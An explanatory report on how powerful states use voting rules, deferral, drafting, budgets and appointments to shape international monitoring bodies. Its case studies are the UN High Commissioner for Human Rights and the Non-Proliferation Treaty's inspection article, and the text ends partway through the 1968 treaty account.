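# How major powers shape, delay or block new international monitoring bodies, from human rights and arms control to AI audits

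## How an international monitoring body is created, and where a powerful state can intervene

An international monitoring body collects information on how states or companies behave and reports on it. Some of these bodies do verification, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, whether a state is keeping a commitment. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Other bodies gather evidence and publish it, such as the commissions of inquiry that the United Nations appoints to investigate abuses in a single country. More recently, governments and researchers have proposed monitoring bodies for artificial intelligence, including an AI audit body, which would test AI models or inspect their developers against agreed standards.

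No world legislature exists to set up an international monitoring body, so states have to agree on it, either through a resolution in an existing organisation or through a treaty. Most of the argument is about the mandate, the text that sets out what the body may examine, how, for how long and to whom it reports. Smaller states often make the proposal, but how far it gets depends a good deal on the major powers. A major power here is a state whose refusal would deprive the body of much of its money, access or subject matter, so which states qualify depends on the case. They include the largest contributors when the issue is the UN's budget, and also a country's own government when the issue is what happens in its prisons.

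### The forums and their rules

All 193 UN members have one vote each in the General Assembly and sit on its six main committees, which consider most items first. Disarmament goes to the First Committee, human rights to the Third and budgets to the Fifth. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the Assembly decides ordinary questions by a simple majority and "important questions" by two-thirds. Important questions include recommendations on peace and security and budgetary questions, and the Assembly can add further categories by a simple majority. Committees decide everything by a simple majority. Both thresholds count only members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. Any delegation can request a recorded vote, which puts each state's position in the published record.

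Delegations often avoid voting. In the most recent session that WFUNA's *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2025) covers, the Assembly adopted 72 per cent of its resolutions without a vote. An Assembly resolution can create a body and pay for it, but it cannot oblige a state to let the body in.

The Economic and Social Council is smaller, with 54 members since 1973. Its Commission on Human Rights was the UN's main human rights forum from 1946 until 2006, when the Assembly replaced it with the Human Rights Council. The new council has 47 elected member states, meets in Geneva and appoints investigators by majority vote. Under the old system, a proposal for a new office or treaty usually had to pass through the Commission, the Economic and Social Council and then the Assembly, and opponents could oppose it again at each level.

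The Security Council has fifteen members and can bind every UN member. The UN Charter requires nine votes in favour for any non-procedural decision, and the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must concur. Any of the five can therefore veto a decision by voting against it, but by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto.

Treaty conferences choose their own rules, and disarmament conferences commonly require consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participating state objects. There is a serious case for this rule, because a weapons treaty achieves little if the states that own the weapons don't join, and few governments will let others outvote them on their own security. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), a paper from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), treats the problem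 as how to balance progress against the legitimacy that consensus gives an outcome.

### One vote under four rules

Suppose 100 states vote for a new monitoring body, 20 vote against, 60 abstain and 13 are absent. Only the 120 yes and no votes count towards a majority.

| Rule | What the sponsors need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 61 of the 120 votes | Adopted |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 80 of the 120 votes | Adopted |
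| Consensus | No objection from any state | Blocked, if even one of the 20 insists |
| Veto | No permanent member voting against | Blocked, if one of the 20 is a permanent member |

The last row is a simplification, because the veto exists only in the Security Council. If the Council's fifteen members divided in the same proportions, about eight would vote for the proposal, two would vote against it and five would abstain. The proposal would fail without any veto, because the Council requires nine votes in favour. Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed for a majority in the Assembly, but not in the Council.

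Under consensus, the opponents can block the proposal without persuading any other state. Under the two-thirds rule, they must persuade 31 of the 60 abstaining states to vote no, since 100 votes to 51 is just below two-thirds. Under a simple majority, persuading all 60 would not be enough, because the proposal would still pass by 100 to 80. If the opponents try to win over supporters instead, they need 21 to switch sides under the two-thirds rule and 40 under a simple majority. Those 40 would produce a tie, after which the Assembly votes again within 48 hours and rejects the proposal if the second vote is also tied. These differences are why states dispute whether a question is "important" and therefore needs a two-thirds majority.

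### From sponsor to inspection

A proposal needs a government to sponsor the text, and preferably a long list of co-sponsors. A major power can try to stop it at this stage by threatening sponsors with the loss of trade, aid or votes on other matters. Direct evidence of this is scarce, but Datt (2025) provides some from the Fifth Committee in *Budget Battles at the UN*, a report for the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a non-governmental organisation. In the report, diplomats describe states taking positions on the budget in exchange for economic or political favours. Datt also reports, at second hand, that some Southeast Asian delegates keep quiet about human rights funding because they fear Chinese retaliation.

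The sponsor then picks a forum, and opponents may argue that it is the wrong one. This is a form of agenda control, which means influence over which questions come up, where and in what order. In the Assembly, a delegation can move that the Assembly has no competence to adopt the proposal, and members must vote on that motion before they vote on the text. Opponents can also take the gentler course of asking for a study first. France's plan for an international satellite agency, for example, went to a group of experts.

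Drafting comes next, and outsiders probably underrate it more than any other stage. Once a first text exists, other states must negotiate to remove anything they dislike. Ireland proposed the treaty that brought in today's nuclear inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it. In larger negotiations, a diplomat appointed as facilitator holds the draft, runs the talks and proposes compromises. This role carries some of the same advantage, so the choice of facilitator is worth contesting. A state that dislikes the body but does not want to oppose it outright can work for a narrower mandate. For example, it can propose that inspectors visit only "with the consent of the state concerned", that the body last one year unless members renew it, or that its reports cover general trends without naming countries. Each change sounds modest and may have a respectable reason.

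Most of the bargaining happens in informal meetings, and the Fifth Committee's have no public records. If the talks do not settle the text, amendments come to the floor, where the order of voting favours them. Members vote on amendments before the proposal itself, starting with the one furthest in substance from the original. An amendment that severely weakens the inspection clause may need only a simple majority. If it passes, the sponsors must either accept a text they no longer want or vote down their own initiative.

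When a proposal comes up for decision, its opponents can also try to defer it by sending it to another session, committee or expert study. Any representative may move to adjourn the debate on an item. After two speakers for the motion and two against, members vote on it immediately, before they reach the proposal itself. This suits undecided governments, which can help stop a proposal without taking a position on its merits. Deferral can last for decades. The UN created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights about four decades after it was first proposed. If the Assembly rejects a proposal outright, it can reconsider it in the same session only by a two-thirds vote.

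A new monitoring body needs money, and states must have a statement of what a UN resolution will cost before they adopt it. According to Datt, an advisory committee of 21 members then examines the estimate and recommends cuts, which stand unless the Fifth Committee explicitly decides otherwise. Since 1986 the Fifth Committee has tried to decide by consensus, so a state that wants a cut can defend it by refusing to agree to its reversal. States that oppose the cut can call a vote, and in recent years they often have, but doing so breaks the consensus that the large contributors value.

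Governments then have to pay their shares of the budget. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China 20 per cent, so late or missing payment by either hurts every programme, whatever amount was approved. Datt puts the resulting real-terms cuts to the UN human rights office at 13 per cent in 2024 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2025.

Open attempts to defund an existing body have been much less successful. ISHR's *Defunding human rights* lists the votes on such attempts from 2018 to 2024, all of which failed. Russia and its allies tried to defund inquiries into countries including Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Russia itself. Israel tried to defund inquiries into the Occupied Palestinian Territory, and the United States voted with it every time. In the round for the 2026 budget, ISHR counted 14 votes for defunding, 85 against and 48 abstentions, yet states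 accepted wide cuts to human rights spending in the same budget. At least 19 states that had backed a country inquiry as members of the Human Rights Council later did not vote against defunding it in New York, though ISHR's count includes states that abstained or did not vote.

ISHR campaigns for this funding, but the states that oppose it have their own arguments. A government that pays a fifth of the costs can reasonably want a say in them. The 47 states on the Human Rights Council in Geneva create costs that all 193 UN members must pay. China says it is seeking efficiencies and supporting development spending, and Russia calls the inquiries into itself and Belarus hostile to both countries.

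A powerful state can also intervene less visibly, through appointments. A monitoring body's members may serve as independent experts, but they still have to be chosen, and the UN General Assembly elects by secret ballot, so nobody can be certain how each state voted. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's candidate defeated Ukraine's for a seat on the UN's budget advisory committee. A former UN official told Datt that sitting members of that committee always win, so the result may reflect incumbency rather than Russian influence.

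A body created by resolution can start work as soon as the resolution is adopted, but one created by treaty must wait until the treaty enters into force. Negotiators can write the entry-into-force clause so that a few states control it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. A lower threshold avoids this problem, but the treaty may then take effect without the states that most need monitoring, and only states that join are bound to admit inspectors. Costa Rica's protocol on prison visits relies on states choosing to join in this way.

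The last stage is access on the ground. The state under examination issues the visas, controls entry to sites and decides how much notice it requires. If it refuses access, investigators may still be able to interview people who have left the country, buy satellite images and collect documents, as the UN's evidence-gathering body for Syria has done. But their findings take longer and are less complete, and the government that kept them out can then complain that they never visited. This is blame shifting, which means acting or speaking so that another party is held responsible for a failed or weakened proposal. States can also do this at every earlier stage.

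### What theories of power predict

Much of a major power's influence may not appear in voting records. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that power also lies in confining decisions to "safe" issues, so that some grievances never come up for decision. One of their examples came from a study of a small American town. The school administrators had real complaints, but they knew that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that its leaders disagreed with them, so they kept quiet and nobody had to refuse them anything. A disarmament conference under a consensus rule is similar. If they are right, sponsors will trim their proposals in advance or never make them, and a count of defeated resolutions will understate what powerful states can do. An early critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), objected that the concept conflates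 covert control with a general bias that nobody directs. That objection matters at the UN, where a monitoring body may be missing because a major power frightened off its sponsors or because no one thought it worth the trouble.

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argued that governments join arrangements that leave them worse off than before because other states have "go-it-alone power". The states that stand to gain can proceed without the others, who can then no longer keep the old situation and find joining less bad than staying outside. Gruber developed the argument using European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Applied to monitoring bodies, it predicts that a state with a good alternative, such as its own satellites and intelligence services, will get most of the terms it wants. It also suggests that smaller states can go ahead alone only where the body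 can do useful work without the major power's money, territory or companies. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised the account of why states join but disputed Gruber's explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives smaller players a larger role, predicting that any new order will come from middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and non-governmental organisations.

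Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes a bargain between weaker states and a leading state. The weaker states receive more formal power (votes, committee seats, vetoes) than their size would otherwise give them. In return, they tolerate the leading state going outside the normal channels on the few matters it cares about intensely, for instance by lobbying the organisation's head or shaping the agenda. They do so because the leading state could otherwise leave, and Stone calls its having alternatives to the organisation structural power. If the interference becomes routine, the organisation loses its legitimacy and the weaker states have less reason to stay. Under this theory, interventions should be rare, happen when the stakes are high, and be less frequent where procedures are public or resemble a court's. Not everyone in the field agrees that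 power is the main cause of informal practice. In the same journal issue, Kleine argued that informal practice in European Union law-making grew up largely to help governments in trouble at home.

Research on blame suggests another reason to prefer the quiet methods. Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians care more about escaping blame than winning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. They therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats and shift responsibility to others. In an international organisation, a state that single-handedly blocks a decision is easy to identify. When a body exists but performs badly, responsibility is harder to assign, and the organisation itself tends to take the criticism. It seems to follow that a major power hostile to a proposal should prefer a weak body to no body, and a long study to a veto.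 It is less clear how often governments then publicly blame the weak body. *Perfect Scapegoats?* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim, 2024), a paper on the International Monetary Fund, argues that they do so less than scholars have assumed, because it damages their own credibility.

### Why motives are hard to prove

It is much easier to establish that a state weakened a proposal than why. Late or reduced payments to the UN, for example, look the same to its treasurer whatever the reason. In the mid-1980s the US Congress passed a law that cut the American share of the UN budget from 25 to 20 per cent unless large contributors got more say over spending. That purpose is written in the statute. But since the 1980s the United States has also paid each year's dues out of the following fiscal year's money, which makes it late for bookkeeping reasons. China has paid very late in recent years and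 has given no explanation.

Bachrach and Baratz answered the complaint that their approach required mind-reading by noting that courts routinely separate intent that someone has stated from intent that a judge infers from conduct. The same distinction works for diplomacy. The best evidence is what officials wrote to each other at the time, in cables, instructions and memoranda, though governments often release these only decades later. The next best is negotiating drafts that show which delegation proposed which deletion. These prove what a state wanted the text to be, but only suggest why. Interviews with participants also help, though participants may misremember events or hold grudges. Datt had both drafts and interviews with 37 diplomats, officials and experts, who spoke anonymously. Nearly every delegate among them named China as the state most hostile to human rights funding. Russia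 declined to meet and China did not reply, so the account of both comes from other people.

A state's conduct over time can also give some indication of its motives. If it supports an inquiry in Geneva, where its vote attracts attention, but works against the inquiry's budget in New York, where few people are watching, its public position is incomplete, although the two delegations may not have talked to each other. A better test is how the state responds when sponsors change the proposal to address its stated objection. If a government calls a body too expensive and then rejects a cheaper version, cost was not the decisive point, but the rejection alone doesn't show what was.

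## The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights: proposed in the early 1950s, created in 1993

The High Commissioner for Human Rights is the UN's most senior human rights official and runs an office in Geneva that reports on how governments treat people. The General Assembly created the post in December 1993, 46 years after a French delegate first suggested something like it. For most of that time governments deferred the idea without accepting or rejecting it, so its history is a good case for studying how deferral affects a proposal.

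### Uruguay's Attorney-General

The French delegate, René Cassin, was a jurist who sat on the Commission on Human Rights. According to Hobbins (2001), in *Humphrey and the High Commissioner*, Cassin wanted a human rights court, with an Attorney-General to help people whose complaints to the Commission had failed. The Consultative Council of Jewish Organizations, a non-governmental organisation, expanded the plan in 1950, and Uruguay took it to the General Assembly later that year. Uruguay wanted to write the office into the covenants, the treaties the UN was then drafting to turn the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding law.

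The proposed official would have had considerable powers. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Uruguay Backs Proposal for Attorney General for Human Rights* reported that the official would receive complaints from individuals and organisations, make a preliminary investigation and then try conciliation. In the version supporters were still promoting in 1963, the official could also start proceedings before a committee that the covenant would set up.

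The main obstacle was the right of individuals to complain. Hobbins found that many governments objected to it, and in 1955 the Secretary-General reported that political conditions ruled out anything beyond complaints by one state against another. Even Agudas Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organisation that supported the office, wanted to limit complaints to governments and recognised organisations, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Agudah Opposes Individual Complaints to U.N. on Human Rights*. Uruguay explained its reasoning in a 25-page memorandum in December 1951, and the Commission annexed the proposal to a report as late as 1954, but nothing came of it.

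The United States was wary of the whole enforcement system in these years. It had proposed putting petitions from individuals into a separate protocol, which Uruguay tried to amend in 1951. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Senate that the country would not join the covenants. He was opposing the treaties that the Attorney-General would have enforced, so his statement is weaker evidence of what Washington thought of the office itself.

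### Costa Rica's milder version

The idea returned in the 1960s in a form meant to alarm governments less. Hobbins traced it through the letters and diaries of John Humphrey, the Canadian who directed the UN's Division of Human Rights. In November 1963 Humphrey supplied a passage for a lecture by Jacob Blaustein, an American oil executive active in Jewish organisations. The passage proposed a High Commissioner who would, at governments' own request, help them and look into alleged violations. Blaustein dismissed the Attorney-General plan in the same lecture, saying few governments would vote for it. Several non-governmental organisations developed the proposal, and Costa Rica adopted it in 1965.

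Richard Gardner, then a State Department official, later gave the department much of the credit and recalled that opposition elsewhere in the US government had delayed the idea. Hobbins makes a good case that Humphrey mattered more. By September 1965, Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, was promising "enthusiastic support" for Costa Rica's proposal.

The largest reduction in the office's powers happened before opponents had a text to attack, as Bachrach and Baratz would have expected. Humphrey could guess what governments would refuse, and he wrote the proposal accordingly.

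Costa Rica first took its proposal for a High Commissioner to the Commission on Human Rights in March 1965, but the Commission never reached the item. The Economic and Social Council debated it that year without a decision, and in December the Assembly returned it to the Commission for study. The Commission set up a nine-member working group under Salvador Lopez of the Philippines and approved a detailed text on 22 March 1967. Cassin, who still preferred his own plan, voted for a motion to delay and then abstained. The Council recommended the same text to the Assembly on 6 June.

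A study that the United Nations (1970) prepared for the Assembly reproduces the draft in full. The Commissioner could:

- advise UN bodies that asked for advice;
- assist a state at its request, and report on that assistance only with its consent;
- read the complaints that people sent to the UN, and bring them to the attention of the government concerned;
- report to the Assembly on human rights developments, including "significant progress and problems", after consulting governments where appropriate.

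The Assembly would appoint the Commissioner for five years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The draft gave the Commissioner no power to enter a country uninvited or rule on a complaint.

Tanzania's stated objection was that this was too weak. It proposed that the Commissioner "initiate action where necessary", that the Assembly elect the Commissioner, and that the duty to consult governments before reporting be dropped. It also wanted a convention to define the office's powers, which would have required another negotiation.

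### Five postponements and a vote on the timetable

On the day the Council endorsed the draft, it invited governments to comment on a High Commissioner "or some other appropriate international machinery". This gave anyone who wanted more time a reason to ask for it. The Assembly put off a decision every year from 1965 to 1969.

| Year | What the Assembly did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Sent the proposal to the Commission for study | Other priorities |
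| 1966 | Postponed it to 1967 | The Commission's study was unfinished |
| 1967 | Postponed it with "high priority" | Heavy programme of work |
| 1968 | Postponed it again, with regret | Could not give it the required priority |
| 1969 | Postponed it with "highest priority" and requested a study | Not enough time |

Supporters went along with some of the delay. On 12 December 1967 Canada, Costa Rica, Dahomey, France, the Philippines, Senegal and Uruguay submitted a one-page draft on the post. This was probably the text of that year's postponement, since the mandate was far too long to fit on a page.

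In 1968, the International Year for Human Rights, the International Commission of Jurists urged readers of *A U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights* (1968) to lobby their governments for the post. The General Assembly's Third Committee had planned to finish its work by 13 December, but on 16 December the post was still last on its list. Delegates spent much of that morning debating whether a resolution on surveillance technology should protect nations as well as individuals, according to the United Nations' *Third Committee, 1642nd Meeting* (1968).

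The study the Assembly requested in 1969 was unlikely to change minds. The Secretariat had said it could compile facts but not judge the proposal's merits, and the study was largely an organised collection of what governments had already said.

By 1970 delegates were arguing about the timetable. France said that the committee had agreed at the start of the session to hold seven meetings on the post, and moved to confirm this. Saudi Arabia proposed five. On 3 December, delegates spent nearly two hours on the question (United Nations, 1970). The Soviet delegate objected that the French plan would leave only one meeting for war criminals and nazism, and called this an insult to the victims of nazism. India's delegate doubted that seven meetings would settle the matter and wanted to protect time for the Economic and Social Council's report. Libya's delegate mentioned housing and the work of UNICEF.

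The Saudi amendment passed by 44 votes to 36, with 20 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies voted for it, as did most of the Arab states and India. France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Costa Rica and Japan voted against, along with several African states including Senegal. The vote is not a reliable guide to support for the post, since Tanzania, which had wanted a stronger Commissioner, voted to shorten the debate, and the People's Republic of the Congo, whose delegate had called the post utopian, voted against shortening it.

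### Why states objected

The Soviet Union opposed the post openly instead of relying on procedural objections. In 1967 its delegate declared it "strongly and resolutely opposed" and asked that nobody describe this as misgivings. The legal argument was that the UN Charter provides for collective action through representative bodies and never entrusts power to one person. Syria added that member states would be giving up their joint responsibility under the Charter. This argument was not strong, because the draft put the Commissioner under the Assembly's authority and the UN already had a High Commissioner for Refugees. The British delegate pointed to that office when the Soviet delegate complained that the title recalled colonial rule.

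Other objections had more force. Saudi Arabia's delegate doubted that any one person could understand so many legal systems and cultures. The Indian delegate argued that governments should first find out whether existing bodies were working, and the Ceylonese delegate worried that money and attention would drift away from the gravest violations. One delegate asked what a Commissioner could do about South Africa or Southern Rhodesia when the Security Council had failed there. The Congolese delegate said that the powers promoting the post had kept the UN's main organs from doing their work. That suspicion was reasonable for a newly independent state that had watched Western governments resist action on southern Africa.

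Libya wanted to wait until states had ratified the human rights covenants before creating the post. Opposition continued after the covenants took effect in 1976, so timing was probably not the main issue for most opponents. They may have mainly feared scrutiny at home. That is a plausible inference for the Soviet Union, but the delegates gave other reasons, and settling the question would require records of their private instructions.

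### From 1977 to 1985

By 1977 the title of the agenda item referred to "alternative approaches" for improving the enjoyment of human rights and no longer named the High Commissioner, which made the post one option among several. Supporters proposed a new draft that autumn, and the Third Committee debated it in November and December, but the Assembly again did not create the post.

A related vote gives some idea of the mood. Belgium proposed asking states to declare in advance whether they would admit investigators under an existing UN complaints procedure, and the committee rejected the proposal by 45 votes to 29, with 51 abstentions. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 69th Meeting* (1977), Cuba's delegate described it as part of a trend towards making states yield sovereignty to an international authority. Guinea's delegate said his country had won its sovereignty through great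 sacrifice, and Mali's said small countries were the most exposed to accusations. Chile, then under military rule, accused Europeans of pursuing small states while avoiding powerful ones. The United States voted for the proposal without saying whether it would admit investigators itself.

By this time, American diplomats had lowered their ambitions. After a session of the Commission during the Carter administration, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* called it an accomplishment that the delegation had kept the idea of a High Commissioner alive when the Soviets wanted to end it.

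A list of documents from UN Geneva shows which states opposed the proposal in the following years. Costa Rica and eight co-sponsors submitted a draft in 1980, and Algeria, Cuba, India and Yugoslavia proposed amendments. The same four did so again in 1981, when Costa Rica had more co-sponsors. Brazil offered amendments in the Commission in 1982 and 1983, as did Cuba and East Germany in 1984. The Soviet Union is not listed as a sponsor of any of these texts, and in 1970 it was also another state, Saudi Arabia, that moved to cut the debate. Moscow may have encouraged some of this opposition, but India, Algeria and Brazil had their own reasons, and a major power has little need to act alone when so many other states object. After 1985, the list has no entries until 1993.

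### Vienna and resolution 48/141

In June 1993 the UN held a World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. As Amnesty International's *A High Commissioner for Human Rights* (1993) explained, the conference called on the General Assembly to consider, as a matter of priority, whether to create the post. The Assembly had formally set itself much the same task in 1967, 1968 and 1969.

This time a decision followed in six months. The Soviet Union, the most determined opponent, had dissolved in 1991. De Zayas, in *The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, credits the easing of hostility between the superpowers with making the revival possible. The United States submitted a draft and Malaysia proposed amendments. A working group under José Ayala Lasso, Ecuador's ambassador, then negotiated a compromise, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 20 December as resolution 48/141. The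 bargaining weakened the post. Hobbins cites a *Far Eastern Economic Review* article from that month whose headline described a human rights chief "with trimmed powers". In February 1994 the Assembly confirmed Ayala Lasso as the first High Commissioner.

| Power | Uruguay, 1950–51 | Costa Rica's proposal, as endorsed in 1967 | Resolution 48/141, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual complaints | Receive them and press them against a state | Read them and pass them to the government concerned | None stated |
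| Investigation | Preliminary investigation of complaints | Only as help that a state requests | None stated, but an "active role" in preventing violations |
| Contact with governments | Conciliation after investigating | Assistance on request | Dialogue with all governments |
| Legal proceedings | Could start them before a committee | None | None |

The 1993 text, resolution 48/141, is weaker than the 1967 draft in several respects. It omits the draft's explicit access to complaints. It calls for an annual report on the Commissioner's own activities, whereas the draft required reports on human rights developments, with an evaluation of problems, as separate items on the Assembly's agenda. The draft also provided for "independence and prestige" under the Assembly's authority. Under the 1993 text, the Commissioner must respect states' sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction, and works under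 the direction of the Secretary-General, who appoints the Commissioner with the Assembly's approval.

In other respects, the office created in 1993 was stronger than the one proposed in 1967. Under the 1967 draft, the Commissioner could assist a state only if it asked, but since 1993 the Commissioner has been able to approach any government. The "active role" clause also comes close to the power of initiative that Tanzania had wanted. The Commissioner also took charge of the UN's existing human rights staff in Geneva, whereas the 1967 draft had offered a panel of up to seven advisers and whatever staff the budget allowed.

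Uruguay's central idea survived in an optional protocol to one of the covenants. Since 1976, the protocol has let individuals complain to a committee of experts, but only against states that have accepted the procedure.

### Did deferral kill the idea?

Deferral did not prevent the office from eventually being created and growing. Its staff rose from 75 people in Geneva in 1997 to 1,442 at headquarters and in 84 field presences by 2019. But deferral left the world without a High Commissioner for the 28 years after Costa Rica's proposal, a period that included the Cambodian genocide and the disappearances in Argentina. A Commissioner with the powers in the 1967 draft might not have achieved much in either case, because the draft depended heavily on the consent of governments.

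Deferral also had some value for the sponsors, who may well have lacked a majority in the 1970s. The fate of the Belgian draft suggests that a vote could have gone badly for them. Postponement evidently did not satisfy the firmest opponents, since Poland wanted to delete the item from the agenda in 1969 and the Soviet Union later hoped to eliminate it altogether. Delay also gave the sponsors time to gain support. Japan considered the post inappropriate in 1967 but favoured it two years later.

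Deferral also doesn't explain everything the mandate lost. Humphrey had dropped the Attorney-General's powers before the postponements began, and the changes between 1967 and 1993 came from a negotiation in which the sponsors wanted nearly everyone to agree. The resulting general wording has proved more useful than it looked. In August 2022 the office relied on resolution 48/141 to publish an assessment of China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, which concluded that crimes against humanity may have taken place. No UN body had asked for the assessment, and China objected strongly. Western states then asked the Human Rights Council to debate the findings, and in October the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

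## Nuclear inspections: Ireland's proposal and the treaty the superpowers drafted

Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually backed the idea and took over the drafting, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that some people now want to copy for AI, but does not require this of states that have the weapons.

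### What Ireland asked for

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began the campaign in 1958, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had nuclear weapons. He wanted the General Assembly to set up a commission to study the danger of these weapons spreading. He also proposed that, while the nuclear powers negotiated on suspending tests, they agree not to supply the weapons to anyone else and other states agree not to make them.

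Neither proposal included inspection. Aiken (1958), in *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, conceded that the lack of inspection was the strongest objection to the bargain, since nobody could reliably detect a bomb that one country had secretly given to another. He thought the disgrace of being caught would deter cheating, and that no power would lightly give away weapons its influence depended on. According to a telegram signed by Dillon, sceptical American officials told the Irish that the Soviet Union had a long history of defying Assembly resolutions.

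The United States was also considering ways to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, which Aiken's plan might have prevented. Aiken got a vote on one paragraph, which recognised the danger. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, and he then withdrew the rest, as he told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). The Soviet bloc voted for the paragraph and Western-aligned states abstained, according to the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll (*The Aiken Factor*, Wilson Center).

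The 1959 resolution added inspection. It suggested that a new disarmament committee consider an agreement "subject to inspection and control", as quoted in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. In *The prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, Ireland's UN ambassador, Boland (1959), explained that the existing nuclear powers would remain the only ones. The Irish plan therefore divided states with nuclear weapons from states without them long before the superpowers drafted the treaty.

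It was less clear which states would be inspected. *Irish Item on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (Stockdale, 1961) reproduces an Irish draft that the American ambassador in Dublin forwarded in August 1961. Under the draft, states would accept the inspection needed to ensure that "each of them" was keeping its promises, but "them" could mean all states or only those without nuclear weapons. A November version in the National Security Archive urged "all states" to facilitate inspection, which plainly included the nuclear powers.

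Ireland then considered exempting the nuclear powers from inspection. On 13 November its delegate Seán Ronan told American diplomats that his government was redrafting the clause to cover only non-nuclear states. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations (1961) reminded Washington that Ronan had earlier said a clause covering everyone would prevent any action, because the nuclear powers could not agree on what inspection they would accept themselves. The State Department objected that naming only the non-nuclear states "prejudges outcome of negotiations" and wanted vaguer wording on inspection.

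Ireland's final text was vaguer still. Ronan (1961) reported to Dublin in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that he had moved inspection from the operative part, where a resolution calls on states to act, to the preamble, "in deference to the Soviet Union". France still could not vote for the text, so Ireland arranged for the committee to adopt it by acclamation. The Assembly also adopted it by acclamation on 4 December 1961.

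Aiken had suggested in the debate that experts from the nuclear powers draft the treaty. Ronan noted that those powers wanted to handle it in their own negotiating body rather than in the UN Disarmament Commission, which included every UN member.

### Identical drafts with a blank article

That body was the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. According to an official State Department history, the United States and the Soviet Union had created it by bilateral agreement. They were its permanent co-chairs. Ireland was not a member, and France had a seat but did not use it. According to O'Driscoll's summary of a 1964 cabinet memorandum, the Irish government was willing to leave the details to the committee and the nuclear powers, who knew more about nuclear energy and had more at stake.

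On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs submitted separate but identical drafts. Article III, on inspection, was blank because they had not agreed on it, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Johnson (1967) defended the unequal bargain on practical grounds. He said that even one nuclear-armed state was too many, but that the issue now was whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse.

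The blank was mostly due to a disagreement over Euratom, the atomic energy organisation of the European Community, whose members were France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom already ran its own inspections and legally owned the fissile material that its members used for peaceful purposes. The United States wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's work without replacing it, while the Soviet Union wanted a single system for everybody.

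A declassified official history (State Department, 2018) records the argument almost day by day. On 1 September the Soviet co-chair, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise without knowing whether Moscow would approve it. The inspections would be IAEA inspections, but states could negotiate the terms "together with other States", which both delegations took to mean that Euratom could negotiate for its members. Roshchin's American counterpart, William Foster, thought this was the best compromise available.

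West Germany and Italy called the text discriminatory and objected to inspecting facilities as well as the material inside them. Italy wanted five years to make the arrangements. It also feared that IAEA inspections might apply automatically if Euratom and the IAEA missed the deadline for an agreement, which diplomats called a guillotine. Because the Soviets would not accept inspection, Canada was willing to drop its own complaint about discrimination, but only if the United States and the United Kingdom publicly agreed to inspection of their peaceful nuclear activities.

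In October the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on common demands. They wanted inspections to apply to material rather than facilities, the IAEA to verify Euratom's own checks, and the treaty to set no time limit that would weaken Euratom's position in the later negotiation.

By then the Americans were worried about running out of time, and they were using the prospect of the smaller states' votes in the Assembly to hurry their allies. Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned the West German foreign minister, Willy Brandt, that if the treaty reached the Assembly incomplete, it would probably come back with many unacceptable recommendations. He added that a large majority there would probably support the earlier Soviet version of Article III.

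On 2 November the Americans proposed that each non-nuclear state accept safeguards (these inspections and the accounting behind them) "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with the IAEA". Roshchin complained that the wording omitted the phrase "IAEA safeguards". Two days later an American delegate, Samuel De Palma, told a Soviet colleague that Moscow was hardly in a position to insist on IAEA safeguards for others when it refused any controls on itself. On 9 November Roshchin offered to accept the rest of the article if the Americans rearranged its first sentence. Foster defended the American wording to the Soviets while privately advising Rusk to take the offer.

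He did not need to give way, since Article III, as the co-chairs presented it on 18 January 1968, kept the American first sentence almost word for word. The article requires each non-nuclear member to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and allows it to negotiate the terms alone or with other states. A speaker in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament called the article the most important new element in the treaty.

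### Changes in New York

The Geneva committee never endorsed the finished treaty. According to a U.S. State Department record, Roshchin said in August 1967 that the committee could not endorse it without unanimity, but that the co-chairs could find a procedural way to send the text to the Assembly. They sent it in March 1968, attaching other members' proposed amendments to the committee's report. The consensus rule meant the other members did not appear to approve the text, but they could not stop it from reaching the Assembly.

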